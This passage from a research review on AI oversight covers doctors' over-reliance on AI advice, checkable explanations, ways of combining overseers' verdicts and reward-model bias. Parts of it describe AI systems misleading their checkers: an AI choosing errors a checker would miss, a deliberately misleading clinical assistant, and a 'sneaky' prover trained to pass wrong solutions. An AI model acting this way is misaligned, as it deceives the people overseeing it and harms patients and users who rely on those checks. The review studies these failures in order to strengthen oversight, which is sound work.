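Another common suggestion is to make people commit to an answer before the AI can influence them. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the rest saw the AI's answer first.

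The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. In those last ten, the sound and the picture on the screen also came from different recordings, which should have been another clue that something was wrong.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. In the last group of recordings, people who decided before seeing the advice were right 52% of the time after seeing it, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Deciding first therefore gave no protection and may have been worse than seeing the advice first.

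Participants who decided before seeing the AI's answer had not lost their skill, because their first answers remained about as accurate as before. But their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants began to doubt themselves instead of the AI. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed this.

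The AI was always wrong about a yes-or-no question, so a participant who realised this could have reversed its every answer and scored 100%. Physicians' experience did not affect the results, but only 11 of the participants were experienced doctors, and 18 were still students.

Xu and colleagues found that order had the opposite effect. Both lay people and physicians did worse with wrong advice when they saw it before making their own diagnosis, and Columbia DBMI concludes in its account that doctors need to think for themselves first. Their study was much larger, and its AI did not get worse during the test. Deciding first may help people who are fairly sure of their answer but not people who are willing to abandon it. In the eardrum study, everyone had first answered each question without AI, and they still gave up more than half of their right answers when the AI contradicted them.

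### Can experts learn that the AI is wrong?

Overseers may eventually see the results of their decisions, but those results can mislead them too. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 doctors to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half as highly sensitive to a drug and half as not very sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it.

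The doctors learned immediately whether each patient had recovered. Even so, they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both.

The doctors' own choices produced evidence that seemed to support the AI. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30. A doctor who only counted recoveries would think the labels were right. To find the mistake, the doctor would have to compare treated and untreated patients within each group.

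The disease was fictitious, so medical knowledge could not help the doctors much. The experiment instead tested general reasoning, and the doctors made the same kind of mistake that members of the public had made in the researchers' earlier work. Expertise in a subject does not necessarily make someone better at noticing that an adviser is unreliable.

### How realistic are these experiments?

Most of these studies used simulated cases, where a mistake could not hurt anyone. The participants also had less information than usual. The doctors listening to heart sounds, for example, could not examine the patient, and those looking at eardrums had only a picture and a brief description. In a real clinic, other evidence might reveal an AI's mistake, but tired and hurried doctors might check less carefully.

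The error rates were often artificial as well. The AI was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms and on half of the written cases in the trial with flawed suggestions. Frequent errors should make people more suspicious, so doctors might accept an even larger share of mistakes from an AI that is almost always right. But researchers also chose many of the errors, and an AI's natural mistakes might be easier or harder to notice. The skin and Barrett's studies used errors from real AI systems and still found over-reliance, so planted errors can't fully explain it.

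Some experiments encouraged participants to trust the AI before it gave wrong advice. The mammography study began with ten correct suggestions, and participants in the heart-sound study were told that the AI was 96% accurate. This may have increased over-reliance, but people who use a good AI at work would also see many correct answers before a serious error. These experiments therefore reasonably imitate a reliable system that suddenly fails, but not a new system that people have good reason to doubt.

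*Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies, which do not establish how large or lasting the effects are. It also describes a much larger trial of breast screening in Sweden, with about 106,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard screening. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, and AI support did not increase the number of cancers that appeared between screenings. Wrong AI advice can therefore lead doctors into mistakes even if they do better with AI overall. But these totals do not show how many of the AI's errors the doctors caught.

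### Honest mistakes and deliberate misleading

Expertise should help people catch an AI's honest mistakes, because the AI hasn't tailored them to the person checking and many will fall within what an expert knows. But an AI that is trying to mislead someone can favour mistakes that the person is unlikely to notice.

Suppose a specialist would recognise a wrong answer to 90 of 100 questions, while a novice would do so for 40. If an AI answers ten randomly chosen questions wrongly, the specialist will catch about nine of the errors and the novice about four. If the AI can predict which errors each person would miss and makes only those, neither will catch any. Expertise still helps, because the AI can mislead the specialist on only ten questions instead of 60, but even one missed error could be serious if the question is important enough.

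In two of the X-rays in the study by Gaube and colleagues, the problem was in a place that doctors are known to overlook, such as behind the heart. Accuracy on these cases was much lower when the advice was wrong than when it was right, a hint that wrong advice can be especially harmful where people already tend to miss problems.

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested 225 physicians in their own field. The physicians made harmful decisions 49% of the time with a misleading assistant and 2% of the time with a helpful one. Experience gave no clear protection, and most of those who made harmful decisions reported nothing unusual about the assistant.

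Experience helped more in the studies of mammograms and brain scans, which did not involve an AI trying to persuade anyone. This suggests that expertise protects people better against accidental errors than against deliberately misleading advice, but the tasks were too different to prove it. A direct test would give experts and novices the same cases, some with accidental errors in the AI's advice and others with advice designed to mislead.

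Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss, even if the AI has no intention of deceiving anyone. An expert who is good at catching a new model's random errors may therefore become less effective as the model learns from that expert's verdicts.

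## Do explanations help novices and experts alike?

An explanation can protect a judge from an AI's mistakes only if the judge can check it more easily than they could answer the question alone. That depends on what the judge already knows. Experiments with doctors suggest that explanations help specialists and near-experts by roughly similar amounts. However, much of the gain may come from doctors agreeing with the AI more often, which does harm when the AI is wrong.

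### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use a maze as an example of a problem where an AI's answer is easy to check. Finding a way through a large maze is slow, but if an AI draws a path, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. They contrast this with an AI that calls a film review positive and highlights the phrases behind its answer. The phrases may all be complimentary even though the review ends by calling the film terrible, so someone checking the answer still has to read the whole review.

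Fok and Weld also compared 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either could alone. In 21 of the other 24, people with the AI did not do better. In the remaining three they did, but they did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. This pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations people could check after the results were known. One of the five successes is also Bowman and colleagues' chat trial, in which people may have checked less than their scores suggested.

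Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the theory directly. In the first of five experiments, 340 people chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half also saw the AI's path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Seeing the path reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, but made no difference in small and medium ones. In later experiments, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to check or when they earned more for a correct answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, perhaps without realising it.

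Following a path through a maze takes no training, so the researchers varied the effort of checking by changing the maze or the explanation. For most questions, the effort also depends on the person. Suppose a judge expects the AI to be wrong with probability q, would notice an error with probability d, and thinks catching an error is worth V minutes of work. Checking is worthwhile if it takes fewer than q × d × V minutes.

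The table applies this to the chemistry case, with q at 10% and V at 60 minutes. The explanation refers the judge to a textbook page on Zaitsev's rule and its exceptions. The numbers are hypothetical, and for simplicity the explanation changes only how long checking takes.

| Judge | Chance of noticing an error | Checking is worth | Time without explanation | Time with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
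| Chemist | 95% | 5.7 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Doctor | 80% | 4.8 minutes | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Lay rater | 10% | 0.6 minutes | 300 minutes | 4 minutes |

The explanation changes only the doctor's decision, because the chemist would check the answer with or without it and the lay rater would not check either way. If the AI improved until it was wrong only 5% of the time, checking would be worth 2.4 minutes to the doctor, who would then stop checking. By this reasoning, near-experts gain the most from an explanation, but they may also stop checking as the AI gets better.

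### The same arrow for two doctors

Suppose an AI reports that a patient has a small pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), and an arrow on the X-ray points to a faint line near the top of the chest. A radiologist checks whether the lung's fine markings continue beyond the line. If they do, the line may only be a skin fold, which can look much like the edge of a collapsed lung. The check takes seconds, and the radiologist might have found the line without the arrow.

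The arrow shows an emergency doctor a line they might have missed, but they still have to decide what it is. Someone who knows what a collapsed lung looks like but has never learned about skin folds may accept a false alarm more readily because there really is a line where the arrow points.

The arrow also helps only when the AI reports a problem. If the AI labels the X-ray normal, there is nothing to point to, and either doctor would have to search the whole image to check. Similarly, a path through a maze is clearly wrong if it crosses a wall, but that does not show that there is no other way out.

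### Arrows, boxes and heatmaps

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested explanatory arrows on 106 radiologists and 117 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight chest X-rays using written advice that was always correct. Half of the X-rays also had arrows showing what the advice was based on. The researchers left two X-rays out of the analysis, one because it was normal and had nothing to mark.

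Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). Only the first gain was statistically significant, but the two gains are close and the main analysis did not test whether they differed, so these results do not show that non-radiologists gained more. The radiologists also had less room to improve, and on the hardest X-ray the arrows seemed to help them substantially too.

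Because the advice was always right, the doctors could earn a point only by agreeing with it. The arrows may have helped them see the problem, or may simply have made the advice more convincing. Gaube and colleagues could not separate these effects and call for tests with incorrect advice.

In a 2024 experiment, 132 radiologists and 88 internal or emergency medicine doctors, most of them still in training, read the same eight X-rays. They looked at each one before seeing advice from a simulated AI, which was right for six of the eight. Some doctors saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison.

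| Advice | Correct diagnoses with a box | Correct diagnoses with a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Doctors did better with the box than with the other kind of explanation when the advice was right. The difference was small when the advice was wrong, and could be due to chance. Doctors also accepted both right and wrong advice more quickly with the box, which suggests that it increased their trust without making them better at spotting mistakes. Every doctor saw one kind of explanation or the other, so the experiment cannot show whether either was better than no explanation.

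With correct advice, non-radiologists did better with a box than with a typical example only when the AI expressed high confidence, while radiologists did better with the box only when the AI expressed low confidence. The non-radiologists may have used the AI's confidence to decide whether to trust the box, while the radiologists may have needed the box only when the AI seemed unsure. Radiologists were also better at noticing bad advice. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated wrong advice about 1.2 points less useful than correct advice, compared with 0.4 points for the other doctors.

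### When the explanation reveals the mistake

Explanations should be most useful when they show that an AI has used irrelevant evidence. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants judged whether patients with sudden breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Half saw only the AI's ratings, and half also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the X-ray the AI had used (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

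Each person judged two cases without AI and six with it. In three of the six, the researchers used models they had deliberately biased. One of these models usually predicted pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. The table shows how much accuracy changed from the 73% participants achieved without AI. Its figures come from Malcom and Smith and from Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

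| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased models, even though they showed what was wrong. The University of Michigan's version of the article includes an X-ray of a patient who did not have pneumonia. The AI had highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

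To catch this mistake, a clinician had to know that the highlighted areas were irrelevant to pneumonia and that the colours showed what the AI's prediction depended on. Most clinicians probably knew the areas were irrelevant, since pneumonia is a lung infection, but medical training does not necessarily teach how to read an AI's explanation. Jabbour similarly says that a clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating. The participants were not radiologists, so the experiment does not show whether specialists would have done better.

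Other studies have tested specialists, with mixed results. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022), four radiologists judged 200 suspicious breast lesions. Their accuracy was 75.0% without AI, 75.3% with a heatmap alone, and 77.8% when they also saw the AI's answer and how certain it was. The heatmaps mostly highlighted the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, whereas the radiologists looked for signs such as asymmetry. Even experts may struggle to check an explanation that does not match how they examine the evidence.

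The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmap-like explanations raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

Specialists can benefit from explanations, at least if the explanation suits the decision they have to make. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports that radiologists looking for lung lesions scored 83.8% with an AI that explained its answers and 79.1% with one that did not (p = 0.010). Both groups detected about 90% of the diseased lungs, so the explanations seem to have helped mainly by reducing false alarms. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of how clinicians assess the spread of cancer, found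 that the type of explanation affected which errors they could detect. One type helped them check individual tumours but not the reasoning behind the overall stage.

### Explanations in words

Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, which are easier to understand than a heatmap, but a novice may still be unable to tell whether those reasons are true. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the model's answer was wrong, people answered correctly only 17.2% of the time if it came with an explanation, and more often if it didn't. Some participants said they had rejected answers because the model didn't explain them.

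Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared explanations with the evidence behind them. They asked 80 members of the public to judge whether claims about subjects such as Neptune's moons were true. Each person judged 20 claims, with one of five kinds of help. ChatGPT wrote the explanations after reading ten Wikipedia passages, and its answers were right 78% of the time.

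| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Reasons for both answers | 73% | 56% |

People judged claims about as accurately with ChatGPT's explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and the explanation cut the time per claim from two and a half minutes to one. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people with the explanation did worse than guessing. Some said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject. If people trusted a less accurate AI just as much, they would do better overall with the passages once its accuracy fell below about 70%.

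When people did reject a wrong explanation, it was most often because they noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about a politician's death and burial false, then gave details that supported it. A person could catch this without knowing anything about the politician.

A fabricated reason can be easy to check too. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a case from the trial in which doctors received flawed suggestions from GPT-4o. The patient had drooping eyelids and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested a different disease, ALS, and cited an electrical test of her muscles that was not in the case notes. Anyone could check the notes for the test, but it takes medical knowledge to see that the other evidence points away from ALS. The trial's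 overall scores do not show how many doctors noticed either problem.

### How much reasoning should an expert see?

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared different kinds of written explanation. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. One group worked without GPT-4. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or its step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

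| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's first choice was right | Gain over working alone | Radiologists followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (p = 0.001) | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.)

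Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its mistakes. The table supports this when the reasoning is compared with a list of five diagnoses. But radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis, so the reasoning does not seem to have made them more critical. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, which would raise the scores of anyone who tended to follow its advice.

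After the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still outperformed a bare diagnosis (p = 0.016). But the advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists also accepted a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%). They may have recognised the right diagnosis themselves, or may not have checked the reasoning closely.

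On cases in their own specialty, radiologists with a subspecialty still gained 13.0 points from step-by-step reasoning compared with working alone (p = 0.003), close to the gain for the whole sample. General radiologists also did better with step-by-step reasoning than with the list of five. The two groups overlapped because participants could name more than one specialty. The result suggests that one format can suit both generalists and specialists, but it provides little evidence about novices because every participant was a radiologist.

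### Giving reasons for both answers

An explanation for one answer makes that answer look good without showing how strong the case for the alternative is. Fok and Weld imagine trying to find the nearest of a maze's three exits. A path to one exit doesn't show which is nearest, but the shortest paths to all three would. They offer this as a conjecture, and it suggests that a judge choosing between answers may need to see the reasons for each.

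Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim. Compared with a single explanation, these two-sided explanations raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's original answer was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that answer was right. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, two-sided explanations would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was right less than 60% of the time. Recchia and colleagues' lay participants also caught more of a model's errors after reading arguments for both answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

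When ChatGPT argued both for and against a claim, Si and colleagues found that judges usually chose the side whose argument seemed stronger. One claim was that a baseball manager ranked third in all-time wins. ChatGPT repeated that he was third when arguing for the claim and said he was fifth when arguing against it. A baseball expert might know the answer, but a novice sees two numbers stated with equal confidence. In some other cases, ChatGPT could not argue convincingly for the false side, or gave the same answer on both sides, which made the choice easier. A more capable model would probably give fewer such clues.

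The trade-off should be better for experts, who can reject a false argument without also losing confidence in a true one. The five diagnoses in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues did not help radiologists in this way, perhaps because the ranking still showed which one GPT-4 preferred. The researchers also suggest that a list of five can look complete and discourage doctors from considering other diagnoses. Neither experiment gave experts equally developed arguments for competing answers.

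### Writing for a weaker checker

Developers could also train an AI to write solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to follow. They then trained a small model to tell right solutions from wrong ones and rewarded a larger model for correct solutions that the small one accepted. They also trained a "sneaky" version of the larger model to write wrong solutions that the small model would accept.

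As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful model's solutions, so making text easier for a weak AI to check also made it easier for people to check. But the same people became worse at judging the sneaky model's solutions. The same process can produce clearer correct solutions or more convincing wrong ones, depending on what the developer rewards. Training the small model also requires known answers, which developers will not have for the questions where they need oversight most.

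The people in this experiment were short of time, and an adult with more time could follow almost every step in school mathematics. A lay rater in the chemistry case doesn't know when a rule applies. An AI could explain in simple steps that Zaitsev's rule favours removing a hydrogen atom from the neighbouring carbon with the fewest hydrogen atoms, which produces 2-methyl-2-butene. The lay rater could confirm every step and still approve the wrong answer, because the rule does not apply to this reaction.

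A solution written for the lay rater might also be worse for the chemist. The chemist needs only a line saying which base was present and why the rule applies, but would have to look for it among steps that seem obvious. If training rewarded the AI for leaving out exceptions that confused weaker checkers, the AI might omit that line too. An AI could instead put the decisive assumption first and the simple steps after it. The chemist could then stop after one sentence, and the lay rater would at least know what to ask a chemist.

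## How should verdicts from overseers of unequal expertise be combined?

A developer who asks several overseers about the same answer has to combine their verdicts. The usual method is a majority vote, which gives a chemist and a lay rater an equal say and can be worse than asking the chemist alone. Giving experts more weight helps, but only if the developer can identify them, and no weighting can undo a mistake that most of the overseers share.

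### One expert and four novices

Suppose five people vote on whether to approve an AI's answer. One is an expert who is right 80% of the time, and four are novices, each right 55% of the time. Their errors are independent. A correct majority needs at least three correct votes, so at least two novices must be right if the expert is right, and at least three if the expert is wrong.

| Novices who are right | Probability | Majority if the expert is right | Majority if the expert is wrong |
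|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1 | 20.0% | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | 36.8% | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | 29.9% | Right | Right |
| 4 | 9.2% | Right | Right |

The majority is therefore right with probability 0.8 × 75.9% + 0.2 × 39.1%, or about 68.5%. The novices overrule a correct expert on 19.3% of questions and a mistaken one on 7.8%. Although every member is better than chance, the panel is 11.5 percentage points less accurate than its best member.

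The best rule for independent judges gives each vote a weight of

w = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the judge's chance of being right and the logarithm is the natural one. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982. It follows from how evidence adds up. If an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, an approval from the expert makes the odds 4 to 1 in its favour (0.8/0.2), while an approval from a novice makes them only 1.22 to 1. Independent votes multiply the odds, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

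The expert's vote has a weight of 1.39 and each novice's has a weight of 0.20, so the expert outweighs six novices who all disagree (1.20) but not seven (1.40). With only four novices on the panel, the weighted vote always follows the expert and is right 80% of the time. Adding three more novices would raise accuracy by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, because all seven would have to oppose the expert to change the verdict, and they would be right only slightly more often than wrong when they did. It would take about 70 novices, voting without the expert, to match the expert's 80%.

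Near-experts are much more useful. If a chemist is right 80% of the time and two doctors are each right 70% of the time, each doctor's vote has a weight of 0.85. The two doctors together can outvote the chemist, so the weighted vote always agrees with the simple majority. This panel is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 80% for the chemist alone. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that the same weights are best for combining AI models' answers to two-option questions, and that a simple majority is the best rule when all the models are equally accurate.

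A judge who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts for the other side. A developer could use even the novices who are right 30% of the time on hard questions by doing the opposite of what they recommend, but only if someone knew which questions those were. A doctor who is right about most reactions but wrong about most exceptions to Zaitsev's rule has a good average, and a single weight based on that average would give the doctor's vote more influence even on the exceptions.

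### Estimating the weights

The most direct way to find a judge's weight is to mix in test questions with known answers. Berend and Kontorovich analyse the case where p is estimated as k/m after a judge answers k of m such questions correctly. With ten test questions, the expert on the panel would get all ten right about 11% of the time. The formula would then give the expert infinite weight, and no number of other judges could overrule them. Each novice would have about a 10% chance of getting eight or more right and looking like an expert.

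When there are few test questions, Berend and Kontorovich also consider using p − 1/2 as the weight, which can never be infinite. It gives the expert 0.30 and a novice 0.05, still a ratio of six to one. But it gives too little weight to an outstanding judge. Someone who is right 99% of the time would get 0.49, less than twice the expert's weight, while the best weight for that person would be 4.60, more than three times the best weight for the expert.

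Test questions also need an answer key, so a developer cannot write them for the questions that nobody can check.

The Dawid–Skene model, which dates from 1979, needs no known answers. It works out how reliable the judges are from how they agree and disagree over many questions:

1. Take the majority verdict on each question as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each judge's verdicts with the provisional answers, and estimate how often that judge approves right answers and how often they approve wrong ones.
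3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is right.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) calls a judge's set of rates a confusion matrix. It also describes a simpler "one-coin" version, which assumes each judge errs equally often on right and wrong answers. Keeping two rates is useful in oversight because some judges approve nearly everything, so their approvals are weak evidence compared with their rejections.

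Suppose the model has arrived at the following rates, and the three judges then vote on a new answer.

| Judge | Approves right answers | Approves wrong answers | Verdict on this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | 80% | 20% | Reject |
| Doctor | 90% | 60% | Approve |
| Lay rater | 90% | 80% | Approve |

If the answer is right, the chance of these three verdicts is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.162. If it is wrong, the chance is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.384. So if the answer had a 50% chance of being right before the vote, it has a 30% chance after it, even though two of the three judges approved it. The model also estimates how often the AI is right. If that figure is 80%, the same votes give the answer a 63% chance of being right, and the combined verdict is to approve it despite the chemist's objection. This may be reasonable, but it means that the more often the AI is right, the stronger the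 objections must be for the panel to reject an answer.

### When the judges share a mistake

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that judges make their mistakes independently, as *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) points out. If they don't, the model can rank the best judge as the worst. Suppose a chemist and four doctors judge 100 answers about chemical reactions, 30 of which involve exceptions to Zaitsev's rule. The chemist is right every time. The doctors always apply the rule, so they are right about 70 answers and wrong about the other 30. Because the doctors always agree, their verdict is always the majority verdict. In step 2, the model therefore estimates that the doctors are right 100% of the time and the chemist 70%. Repeating the steps never corrects this, because those rates lead back to the same answers.

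A majority vote would give the same wrong answers, but it would not also label the chemist as unreliable. Gao and Zhou (2013) likewise note in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* that majority voting holds up when a model's assumptions are false, while the Dawid–Skene method can perform poorly. A few test questions about exceptions would expose the doctors' mistake, but the developer would have to suspect it first.

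A group's combined weight should also depend on whether its members share mistakes. Seven novices who disagree with the expert should outweigh the expert, with a total weight of 1.40, if they reached their views independently. If all seven read the same web page, they should count as one novice, with a total weight of 0.20.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for AI judges, using the formula

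effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is 0, every vote counts in full. If φ is 1, all the votes together count as one. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. At that correlation, no number of additional judges could raise the total above about 2.6.

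Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts. Weighting the models by their accuracy raised the panel's score only from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method lowered the score to 70.7%, but raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on another of Kohli's tests. The best single model did about as well as the panel or better on every test, though finding that model also requires an answer key.

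Repeated votes from one model add even less information. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 between repeated votes from the same Qwen3 model, and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. By Kohli's formula, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. On comparisons designed to mislead judges, the smallest Qwen3 judge scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

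A panel can still outperform each of its members, as one did in *SynthAVE* (2026). The panel used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check product descriptions for online shops, and the paper estimated that together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

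Kohli estimates that ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same questions, about twice as many as the nine models. That suggests people's mistakes are more varied than the models', but the questions were ordinary sentences that anyone could understand. Specialists who trained together may have more mistakes in common.

### Votes, confidence and discussion

Stated confidence is the easiest substitute for a known accuracy, because collecting it takes only one more question. It fails when people are confidently wrong, which the persuasion experiments showed to be common. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested confidence weights and discussion alongside its experiments on single judges. For the votes, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three after the experiment. The members of each group had read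 the same debate but had never spoken to one another.

| Who decided | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Three people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Individuals who then talked in small groups | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Individuals who then talked with two AIs | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

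Both kinds of vote improved significantly with debate (p = 0.028). Guessing would produce a result as far from 50% as 65.3% only about 1% of the time, so these panels give better evidence than the single judges did that people can beat chance after a debate. But the weights added only two correct verdicts (47 instead of 45), and their advantage was the same size before anyone had read a debate.

The panel's makeup mattered far more. When at least two of the three members had started with the true general belief about the topic, the weighted vote was right 86.1% of the time after the debate. When at least two had started with the false one, debate raised the vote's accuracy from 19.4% to 44.4%.

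The group discussions involved two to four people and a neutral coordinator, and lasted three to ten minutes. During the discussions, seven people gave up a right answer and six gave up a wrong one. Average confidence nevertheless rose from 56 before the debate to 71 after the discussion. This rise was not a sign of better verdicts.

Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with assigned beliefs as before, discuss each debate. When the copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Most of the loss came from panels in which two of the three judges held the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time when the panel had to agree and 25.1% when it didn't.

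Among identical judges, those in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than a wrong one. The pattern reversed in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, where minority judges abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). In panels of seven identical judges, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. The researchers also gave the varied judges different personas, so we can't tell whether the models or the personas made the difference, and they did not test a simple vote among varied judges.

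These results favour collecting verdicts separately and then counting them, at least when the judges think alike. Discussion would let an expert share what the others don't know, as the chemist could by explaining about bulky bases. The experiment does not show whether one expert could persuade the others, because its groups consisted mostly of non-experts.

### What a reward model learns from mixed labels

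In RLHF, developers usually train the reward model, which imitates raters, on all the raters' choices between pairs of answers instead of holding a vote on each question. The standard statistical model of these choices assumes that all raters share one set of preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that ignoring differences in expertise can bias the rewards.

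Suppose 100 raters each compare a right answer about a reaction with a wrong one. Ten are chemists, who choose the right answer 90% of the time. Thirty are doctors, who choose it 30% of the time because they rely on a half-remembered rule, and 60 are lay raters, who choose it 45% of the time because the wrong answer reads better. In total, 45 of the 100 raters choose the right answer. The standard model sets the difference in reward between two answers to the log odds that a rater prefers one over the other, so the right answer scores 0.20 less than the wrong one. With labels from the chemists alone, it would score 2.20 more.

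Training can turn this slight preference into a strong one. In the usual formula, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(Δr/τ), where Δr is the difference in reward and τ controls how far the AI may move from its earlier behaviour. If the AI started out equally likely to give either answer and τ is 0.1, after training it would give the right one only 12% of the time, even though 45% of the raters' labels were correct.

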